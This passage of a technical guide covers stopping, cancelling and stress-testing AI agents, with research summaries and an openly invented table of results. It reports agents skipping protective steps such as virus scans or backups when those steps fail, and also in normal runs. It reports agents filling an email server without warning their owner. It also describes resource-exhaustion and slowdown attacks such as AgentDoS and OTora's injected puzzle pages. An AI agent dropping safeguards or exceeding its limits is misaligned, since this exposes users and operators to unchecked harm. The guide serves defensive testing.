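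A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also doesn't guarantee cancellation, because a remote agent may be unable to cancel a task at its current stage or may already have finished it. In one implementation, a reply with the status "canceled" acknowledges the request but doesn't prove that the work has stopped, according to Agno's documentation, *Cancel Agent Task*. A2A also doesn't cover the tools that a remote agent uses internally, so the caller can't check whether the agent has cancelled its calls to them.

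### Aborted model calls and leftover work

Each provider decides how to charge for a model call that the program aborts. The provider has usually processed the whole input before the first word of the answer appears, and it may keep generating text for a while after the connection closes. An operator should assume it will be charged for the full input, and possibly for all the output the call was allowed to produce, unless the provider's terms differ.

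Aborting a streamed call can also leave the gateway without a final token count, because the provider may report it only at the end of the answer. The gateway should then keep the full reservation charged to the budget, as it does after a timeout. An operator can test how its provider bills aborted calls by aborting several of known size and checking the bill.

Aborting one model call saves little money. On Claude Haiku 4.5 at the June 2026 prices, a 4,000-token answer costs two cents. Stopping the earlier 50-step example after step 10 avoids another 2.56 million input tokens, which would cost $2.56 without caching.

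Background jobs can cost more, because they may run for hours after the agent has stopped. The gateway should record every job, sub-agent and remote task when it starts, along with its deadline and how to cancel it. This record has to survive a crash, and the Tasks specification also advises clients to store task numbers permanently. After a stop, a small program without a language model can go through the list until each one has finished, stopped or expired.

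Some tools will keep running despite every request to stop. If they act through the company's accounts, the operator can revoke their access. Access also ends automatically if each run has temporary credentials that expire soon after its deadline. The tool may still run on its own computer, but it can no longer place orders or change files on the company's behalf.

### Actions that may or may not have happened

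A payment that times out may still have gone through, so retrying without checking can result in a second payment. An attacker who can block replies but not requests can cause a payment with every attempt, so three attempts at a $200 payment would cost $600.

Cancellation doesn't resolve this uncertainty. A cancellation message can reach an MCP server after it has finished the work and even after it has sent its reply. According to the specification, the client should ignore that late reply. For a payment, the reply may be the only immediate proof of what happened, so the gateway should log it even if it doesn't pass it to the agent. According to *Method*, Google Cloud's documentation for cancelling long operations, clients can also check whether an operation completed despite the cancellation.

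An idempotency key makes a retry safe if the receiving service supports it. The key is a unique value that identifies one intended action. The service stores it together with the result, and if it receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. For the payment, the process works like this:

1. The program creates the key and saves it with the recipient and amount before the first attempt.
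2. It sends the payment with the key.
3. If the call times out, it sends exactly the same request with the same key.
4. If the outcome is still unknown, it looks for the payment in the bank's records.
5. If the records don't settle the question, it stops and asks a person.

The program has to create the key, because a model that replans might treat the retry as a new payment and give it a new key. The key also has to survive a restart. It won't prevent a duplicate payment if the agent switches to another payment service, which has no record of the first attempt. Services may delete keys after a while, so a run that resumes days later should check the records before it retries.

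The bank may still be processing a payment that has no record, so before treating it as failed, the program should wait until the request can no longer take effect or ask the bank to confirm that it has rejected the payment. The same problem arises with emails, orders and file deletions. Reading a web page twice is harmless, so the gateway only needs these checks for actions that change something.

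### How recovery can remove safeguards

Stopping a failing tool can create another risk if the tool was a safeguard. Ma and colleagues studied tasks that require a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, backing up a file before changing it, or checking access before querying a database. Their attacker can only make this step fail temporarily and can't add instructions or change tool descriptions. The agent may still look for another way to finish the task and skip the protective step.

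The experiment covered seven models and 12 kinds of task in 756 runs. When the protective step was made to fail, agents dropped the protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). With randomly placed failures, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the user's task, so checking only for task completion would miss the problem.

Agents also skipped protections in 33.5% of normal runs, where nothing had failed, so much of the danger did not depend on a failure. The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 runs with targeted failures, while GPT-4.1 mini ignored it from the beginning in 25 of 36. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

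Clearer error messages didn't reliably help. In a further experiment, the tool reported that the protective step had failed, was incomplete or had an unknown outcome. Whichever it reported, agents dropped the protection in 30% to 34% of runs. In 68 runs, they continued with an unprotected action even after a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro drop the protection much more often, in 7 of 36 runs with one failure and 20 with three, but had no such effect on Qwen Plus.

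An operator can make the same mistake with a circuit breaker. If the breaker for a virus scanner opens, the agent receives the same kind of failure that this attack uses. The gateway should therefore block uploads whenever the scanner is unavailable, unless another approved scanner has checked the file.

Ma and colleagues built a defence called ARGUS that attaches the requirement to the action. The host records that an upload needs a scan and valid permission, regardless of which tools the agent chooses. A scan counts only for the exact contents and destination it covered, so changing the file afterwards invalidates the scan. The agent can propose another route, which ARGUS first tries on copies. ARGUS then checks every requirement again immediately before the real action.

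The researchers compared three versions of the agent in 864 runs. All 97 cases of lost protection occurred in the undefended version, and the two versions with ARGUS had none in 576 runs. This is roughly the result to expect from a gate that every sensitive action has to pass. The result doesn't cover tools that bypass the gate or rules the host has defined incorrectly.

Agents left many tasks unfinished when the gate only blocked unsafe actions. During failures, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks this way, but 21 of 33 when it also received guidance on safe alternatives. With the same guidance, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The agents rarely tested new plans on copies, so the improvement came mainly from the gate and the guidance. Refusals that state the missing requirement and an approved way to meet it are therefore worth adding even to a much simpler gateway.

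Permissions can also change while a run is paused. In scripted tests without a model, Ma and colleagues tried 112 actions whose permission had expired, changed or become impossible to check. A version that relied on the permission from the start of the session allowed all of them, while one that rechecked permission before each action refused them all. When a payment's fee rose from 20 to 21, the earlier approval no longer applied, even though the new fee was within the allowed limit.

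### What to tell the user, and who may resume

The user needs to know which actions have an unknown outcome and what work may still be running, as well as the partial results, the reason for stopping and the cost so far. In the invoice example, the program could report that the agent saved A and C, that B timed out three times, and that nothing is still running.

The interface should also distinguish a requested stop from a completed one. After the user presses "stop", it can show "stopping" until every tool and sub-agent has confirmed to the gateway that it has stopped. If one never confirms, the message should name it, because a user who thinks everything has stopped may repeat an order by hand.

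The right person to resume depends on what the breaker covered and why it opened:

| What stopped | Who may resume it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | The program | Trial calls succeed |
| A run that needs a login or more money | The user, within the operator's limits | The user removes the obstacle or approves the extra cost |
| A run with a suspected attack or an unknown payment | The operator | Someone removes the hostile material or finds out what happened to the payment |
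| The whole service | The staff responsible for it | They find the cause and restore part of the traffic as a test |

The agent should never be able to resume its own run, since instructions on a hostile page could then cause it to do so. Fowler recommends that operations staff be able to open or reset a breaker by hand. This helps when the automatic signals miss an attack, but the system should log who did it and why.

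Before resuming a run, the program has to confirm that the old work has ended, or two copies of the same task may run at once. It also has to check permissions again and carry over the old counts and spending totals. In A2A, a cancelled task can't restart, so the client starts a new interaction that refers to the earlier one, as A2A Project's *life of a task* describes. The new task gets a new ID, so a gateway that tracks spending by task ID would give it a fresh budget. The gateway should track spending by the original user request instead.

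## Checking that the limits work

A limit can appear in an agent's settings and still fail to stop a run. It may apply to the wrong loop or reset whenever a new session starts. An operator can find some of these faults by examining the code, which takes little effort and covers paths that a test might never trigger. Others only appear when the agent runs, so the operator also has to run test attacks and measure what happens.

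### Finding unlimited loops in the code

The July 2026 study *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program that searches an agent's source code for endless loops without running it (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"). Many of these loops don't look like loops in the code. A developer may only tell a framework that the model can call a tool and that the result goes back to the model, and the framework then repeats the two. IAL-Scan has rules for eight such frameworks. It turns each project into a graph of model calls, tool calls and changes to stored data, then works in three stages:

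1. It finds each path that can repeat, meaning a series of operations that leads back to its own start.
2. It checks whether the path reaches a costly operation, such as a model call, or makes the history grow.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

The last check is the hardest, because a limit close to a loop may not apply to that loop. Suppose a framework's turn limit allows an agent ten turns per attempt, and another model grades each attempt and sends it back until it is good enough. The turn limit caps the length of each attempt but not the number of attempts. IAL-Scan also doesn't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output, a tool's reply or an error, because an attacker may be able to influence all of these.

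The study's main example comes from bisheng, an open-source agent platform. Part of its code handles requests to models from the provider Moonshot, which can ask for web searches:

1. The code sends the message history to the model.
2. The model's reply includes the reason it ended. If the reason is a tool call, the loop continues.
3. If the tool is web search, the code adds the reply and a record of the tool call to the history.
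4. The code returns to the beginning with the longer history.

The loop ends only when the model stops issuing search calls, so text that gets it to keep searching could keep the loop going. A command that appears to end the loop exits only an inner loop over the tool calls in one reply. The loop needs its own counter because the rest of the program treats this whole component as a single model call, so a step limit in the surrounding agent would probably count a hundred searches as one step.

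IAL-Scan found a similar fault in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as an example for other developers. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds a request for a real one and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

### What a precision of 91.9% leaves out

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python projects. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and a language model then discarded those that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 unlimited loops in 47 projects, so IAL-Scan's precision, the share of its reports that were correct, was 91.9%. The six false alarms were loops with limits that are hard to recognise, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default of three rounds.

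To estimate how many loops IAL-Scan missed, the researchers also had a coding agent and a plain language model search the 264 projects, then reviewed 239 places that only these two had reported. Seven were real loops, so IAL-Scan had found 68 of the 75 known loops, or 91%. Its true share is probably lower, because the other two searches were incomplete. The coding agent ran out of time or failed in 75 projects, and the language model read only 12,958 of 34,634 files, some of them only in part. Neither searched the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates.

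The results also vary between runs. The code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops remained after the language model's review in three runs. With a smaller model, only 41 remained. An operator checking a single project can avoid this by reviewing every candidate by hand, since there was little more than one per affected project on average.

The researchers counted a loop as confirmed if they found no effective limit in the code, without having to make it run forever. IAL-Scan can't tell whether an existing limit is low enough, so a loop with a cap of 1,000 rounds may pass. It covers only Python projects that use the eight frameworks, and it leaves out runs that make no progress for reasons the code doesn't reveal, so an agent that passes still needs to be tested while it runs.

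### Exhausting memory and disk on purpose

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) introduces AgentDoS, a tool that attacks a running agent until the agent stops responding. AgentDoS targets memory and disk space rather than tokens. The best way to exhaust either one depends on when the agent releases it. In this table, a turn is one user message and all the work it leads to, and a session is a conversation of several turns. The last column counts the flaws AgentDoS found.

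| When the agent releases the resource | How an attacker exhausts it | Example | New flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the turn | One very demanding request | Loading the same large page many times | 17 |
| After the session | Many requests in one session | Keeping every database result in memory | 5 |
| Never | Requests spread over many sessions | Keeping every downloaded file | 14 |

AgentDoS first analyses the code to find where the agent stores data and when it releases that data. It skips places that a user can't influence or that already have a size limit. A language model then reads the agent's instructions and the relevant code, and writes an ordinary request that should reach one of the remaining places, such as a request to download a file.

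AgentDoS sends the request, measures its effect and has the language model refine it. Early refinements aim to reach the right part of the code, and later ones aim to use more memory or disk. If the data lasts for a session, AgentDoS sends all requests in the same session. Otherwise, it starts a new session each time.

The score for resource use also depends on when the agent releases the resource. If M is the machine's total memory or disk space, the score is

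$$100\times\frac{M_{\text{peak}}-M_{\text{start}}}{M}\quad\text{or}\quad 100\times\frac{M_{\text{end}}-M_{\text{start}}}{M}.$$

The left formula uses the highest level during the request and applies to resources that the agent releases after the turn. The right formula uses the level after the request and applies to all other resources. A 300 MB file on a 10 GB disk scores 3 on the left formula even if the agent deletes it immediately, but it scores 3 on the right formula only if it remains after the request.

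AgentDoS found 36 new flaws in 16 of the 20 open-source agents tested, and 15 of the flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Of the 2,025 places that stored data, 8.6% never released it, but these accounted for 14 of the 36 flaws. An operator who resets the machine after every test run would miss flaws of this kind.

AgentDoS reports a flaw only after the agent stops responding, so all 36 flaws it reported were real. But each agent had only the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk if its developers named no minimum. A larger server would take longer to exhaust.

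To estimate how many flaws AgentDoS had missed, Luo, Dai and colleagues checked 103 randomly chosen places that it hadn't reported, and found two that an attacker could exploit. They calculate that AgentDoS found 36 of 38 known flaws, or 94.7%. But the sample covered only about one in 20 of the unreported places. If the rest contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 39, more than the 36 it found. Two cases are too few for a good estimate, so the true number missed could be anywhere from about five to more than a hundred.

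The test took about six hours of computing per agent and $44 in model use. An operator can afford this, but needs the agent's source code to run the test.

### Storage that outlasts the session

One of the flaws was in an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Each download had a 30-second timeout, which the researchers estimated would limit it to about 300 MB, and a session ended after about ten messages. One session could store about 3 GB. But the agent never deleted the files, and an attacker could keep starting new sessions. A 10 GB disk would fill up on the 34th download, during the fourth session.

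An operator can find this fault by using a session's full allowance, ending the session and checking whether disk use returns to its starting level. The check should cover the whole disk. SuperAGI, another agent in the study, deletes the files in its working folder after each chat, but a download with a specially chosen filename could be saved outside that folder and would not be deleted. AgentDoS missed this flaw and one other.

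AutoGPT, an open-source agent, fixed a similar download flaw by limiting each file to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and by deleting the folder after the task. But 11 tasks running at the same time could still fill a 10 GB disk, so the server also needs a limit on total storage.

Storage can also run out in an outside service that the agent uses. In a test from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents to remember their conversations with her, so each kept a growing file. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB. After about ten emails, the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working, although each agent had a 20 GB disk. The agents hadn't warned the owner. A single exploratory test can't establish a success rate, but this attack needed only about 100 MB and no technical skill. An operator should list every mailbox, database and cloud folder that the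 agent can write to, and test the storage limit of each.

### Slowing an agent without changing its answer

A test that looks only for crashes and wrong answers misses attacks that make an agent slow. *OTora*, a 2026 ICML paper by Li, Mu and colleagues, presents a tool that searches for such attacks automatically. A short text in a web page or instruction leads the agent to open a page the attacker controls. That page contains a difficult puzzle and a standing instruction to reason at length. The instruction stays in the agent's history, so it also lengthens later steps.

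OTora chooses between versions of the attacker's page by running the whole agent and scoring the extra reasoning, whether the task still succeeds, and how consistent the effect is. The results below are for an online shopping agent after it has opened the page. The reasoning token counts include only visible output.

| Model | Time, normal | Time, attack | Increase in reasoning tokens | Correct, normal | Correct, attack |
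|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 18 s | 170 s | 5.1 times | 92% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 30 s | 325 s | 9.7 times | 95% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s | 310 s | 9.1 times | 96% | 96.3% |

All three agents would pass a test that checked only their answers. But according to the conference summary of *OTora*, a shopping agent that takes minutes to put one item in the cart isn't usable, even if the result is correct.

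The agent first has to open the attacker's page. OTora achieved this in 95% of cases with full access to Llama's internal values, when it placed the text in a web page. It succeeded in 58% with access only to GPT-3.5-Turbo's outputs. Li, Mu and colleagues suggest multiplying these rates by how often the puzzle then took effect, which gives about 87% for Llama and 48% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In another of the paper's tests, the rate at which the Llama agent opened the page was 74%, so the 95% figure may be optimistic. Both models are also old, and the results don't show how well current ones would resist.

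The search takes an attacker little money or time. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, finding a text that leads the agent to the page cost $9.75, and improving the page took 900 agent runs and half an hour. An operator can therefore run such a search on its own agent, rather than testing only with attacks written for a different agent.

OTora counts an agent that gives up early as a success for the defence, because the attacker wanted it to keep working. The user still doesn't get an answer, so an operator has to count both long runs and failed tasks as harm.

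Li, Mu and colleagues argue that a tight budget cuts off difficult legitimate tasks, while a loose one lets a slow attack through. A two-minute deadline would easily separate the average times in the table, but it probably wouldn't catch an attack that only doubled the time. A test should therefore include weak attacks as well as the strongest one.

### A test plan

An operator can combine these methods in one plan:

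1. Choose at least 20 real tasks, including the longest ones, whose results a program can check.
2. Set up a copy of the agent with test accounts and simulated payments. Set a separate spending cap that stays on throughout.
3. Run each task without an attack, both with and without the agent's limits.
4. Attack the same tasks with one kind of attack at a time, such as a replanning cycle, an oversized image, a huge tool result, a tool that keeps asking for another call, a tool that never finishes, and a page with a puzzle.
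5. Repeat each attack at several intensities.
6. At the highest intensity, switch off each limit in turn.
7. Run many tasks at once.

Bounded Autonomy used the same tasks with and without attacks, which prevents an easy set of tasks from making a defence look good.

The intensities should lie on both sides of each limit. For a limit of 2,000 tokens per tool result, the test tool could return the following:

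| Tokens the tool returns | Tokens that should reach the context |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 |

If the number of tokens reaching the context keeps rising beyond 2,000, part of the result is bypassing the limit. The 1,900-token result tests whether the budget for the whole run works, because an attacker who knows the limit could stay just below it and still add 57,000 tokens with thirty such results.

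Switching off one limit shows how much it contributes. If nothing changes, another limit may have stopped the attack first, or the attack may never have reached this one. The operator can find out which by rerunning the attack with only this limit on. Otherwise, a working token budget can hide a broken replan cap, because the run still stops, but only after using nearly all its tokens.

Six attacks at four intensities, with the limits on and off, make 48 combinations. Switching off each of eight limits in turn for each attack adds another 48. With 20 tasks, these 96 combinations require 1,920 runs, which cost at most $3,840 if the separate cap is $2 per run. The operator can reduce the number of runs by switching off only the limits that each attack should reach.

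### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The provider's counts for all model calls | Leaving out sub-agents and retries |
| Time | Until the user gets an answer, and until all work ends | Stopping the clock at the answer |
| Money | The provider's bill and the fees for paid tools | Testing only with a working cache |
| Task success | A check of the files or records the task should produce | Relying on the agent's own report |
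| False stops | Clean runs that a limit ended or damaged | Counting only runs that ended early |
| Work after the stop | Model calls, tool calls and processes that continue | Looking only at the agent's own log |
| Memory and disk | Levels before, during and after each session | Resetting the machine between runs |

The log for each run should also record which limit or breaker signal stopped the run, so the operator can see whether the intended limit worked.

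Averages can hide a rare run that uses far more tokens than the others. If 99 runs use 140,000 tokens each and one uses 10.4 million, the average is about 243,000, which looks moderate. The results should therefore include the highest value as well as the average.

Work that continues after a stop may use very few tokens. In another test from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other. They continued for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, less than half as many as the harmless ten-step run in the earlier examples. A token budget would probably not catch such a loop. After each stop, the operator should list all processes, scheduled jobs and remote tasks, and check again after the last deadline.

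### How many clean runs are enough

Measuring false stops requires knowing whether a stopped run would have succeeded. The operator can run clean tasks with the limits in recording mode, where the program records when a limit would have stopped the run but lets it continue. If the run then succeeds, the limit would have caused a false stop. The separate spending cap still has to be active during these runs.

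Recording mode doesn't work for limits that change what the model sees, such as a cap on result size. For these, the operator has to compare success rates with the limit on and off, which takes many more runs. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 76% to 71% with 80% probability requires about 1,200 independent runs with the limit on and another 1,200 with it off.

If an operator sees no false stops, the true rate may still be above zero. Suppose each clean run has a probability p of a false stop. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

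$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean runs without a false stop | Rate the result supports |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
| 100 | Below 3% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

If the true rate of false stops were 1%, 300 runs would pass without one only about 5% of the time. If one false stop occurs in 300 runs, the result supports only the claim that the rate is below 1.6%. To support a rate below 1%, the operator would need 473 runs with no more than one false stop.

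The runs also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives 300 runs but only 30 different tasks. If false stops depend mainly on the task, the result is closer to the first row of the table than to the third. Three hundred different tasks give much better evidence, and an operator can often take them from past requests. The runs should include busy hours, because slow tools can trigger time limits that runs on a quiet test machine never reach.

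### Running many tasks at once

A limit per run doesn't cap total use, so the operator also has to test the budget that all runs share. It can set this budget to 3 million tokens, enough for ten runs of 300,000, then start 50 attacked runs at once. Total use should never exceed 3 million tokens, and runs that can't start or continue should receive a clear refusal.

This test needs many repetitions because some faults appear only when two runs check the balance at almost the same moment. A fault that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 repetitions. The operator should also restart the gateway during some tests to check that runs in progress don't lose their counts or receive a new budget.

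Some clean tasks should run alongside the attacked ones. If they become slower or fail, the attack is reaching other users through the shared machine, quota or circuit breaker. The user whose run fails may not be the one who caused the problem. Luo, Dai and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill the storage almost to its limit and leave the next ordinary user to exceed it. Measuring storage per user shows who filled it.

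### An example of test results

The following numbers are invented and describe an agent with a budget of 300,000 tokens per run. Each clean row covers 300 runs of different tasks, and each attack row covers 100. The runs "with limits off" still had the separate $2 cap.

| Test | Average tokens | Highest tokens | Average cost | Average time | Success | Runs a limit stopped | Runs with work after the stop |
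|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, limits only recording | 142,000 | 410,000 | $0.17 | 2.0 min | 84% | 8 (recorded) | – |
| Clean, limits on | 139,000 | 296,000 | $0.17 | 2.0 min | 83% | 7 | 0 |
| Large tool result, limits off | 900,000 | 1,500,000 | $1.08 | 4.1 min | 79% | – | – |
| Large tool result, limits on | 151,000 | 297,000 | $0.18 | 2.1 min | 81% | 3 | 0 |
| Replanning cycle, limits off | 1,300,000 | 1,660,000 | $1.56 | 14 min | 20% | – | – |
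| Replanning cycle, limits on | 175,000 | 298,000 | $0.21 | 2.6 min | 65% | 30 | 0 |
| Replanning cycle, only the replan cap off | 280,000 | 300,000 | $0.34 | 4.0 min | 22% | 78 | 0 |
| Tool that never finishes, limits on | 110,000 | 240,000 | $0.13 | 8.5 min | 58% | 40 | 12 |

The operator should set the requirements before seeing the results. For example, they could require a false-stop rate below 1% at 95% confidence, no run above its budget, no work after a stop, and at most twice the normal number of tokens per completed task.

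The agent stays within its budget in every test with the limits on. Dividing average tokens by the success rate gives about 167,000 tokens per completed task in clean runs and 269,000 during the replanning cycle. Without the replan cap, the agent still stays within its budget, but success falls from 65% to 22%, and each completed task takes about 1.3 million tokens. The true effect of the replanning cycle with limits off is probably larger than the table shows, because the $2 cap ended many of those runs.

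If three of the eight runs that the limits would have stopped went on to succeed, the false-stop requirement isn't met, because three false stops in 300 runs support only a rate below about 2.6%. The operator can look at what those three tasks had in common, raise the limit that affected them, and test on new tasks. The difference between 84% and 83% success could easily be chance.

The test with the tool that never finishes used the fewest tokens and cost the least of any in the table, but its result is the most serious. In 12 of the 40 stopped runs, work continued after the stop, so a user might repeat an order that the agent was still placing. The agent should not be released until cancellation works, however good the other numbers are.

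Suppose the 50 simultaneous runs also used 3.4 million tokens from a shared budget of 3 million. Every run stayed below its own limit, but the shared limit failed, probably because several runs checked the balance before any of them reserved tokens. After fixing this and the cancellation fault, the operator has to repeat the clean runs as well as the two failed tests, because a stricter deadline or a slower budget check can cause new false stops. The operator also has to repeat them after changing the model, because this can change how many steps and tokens an ordinary task needs.
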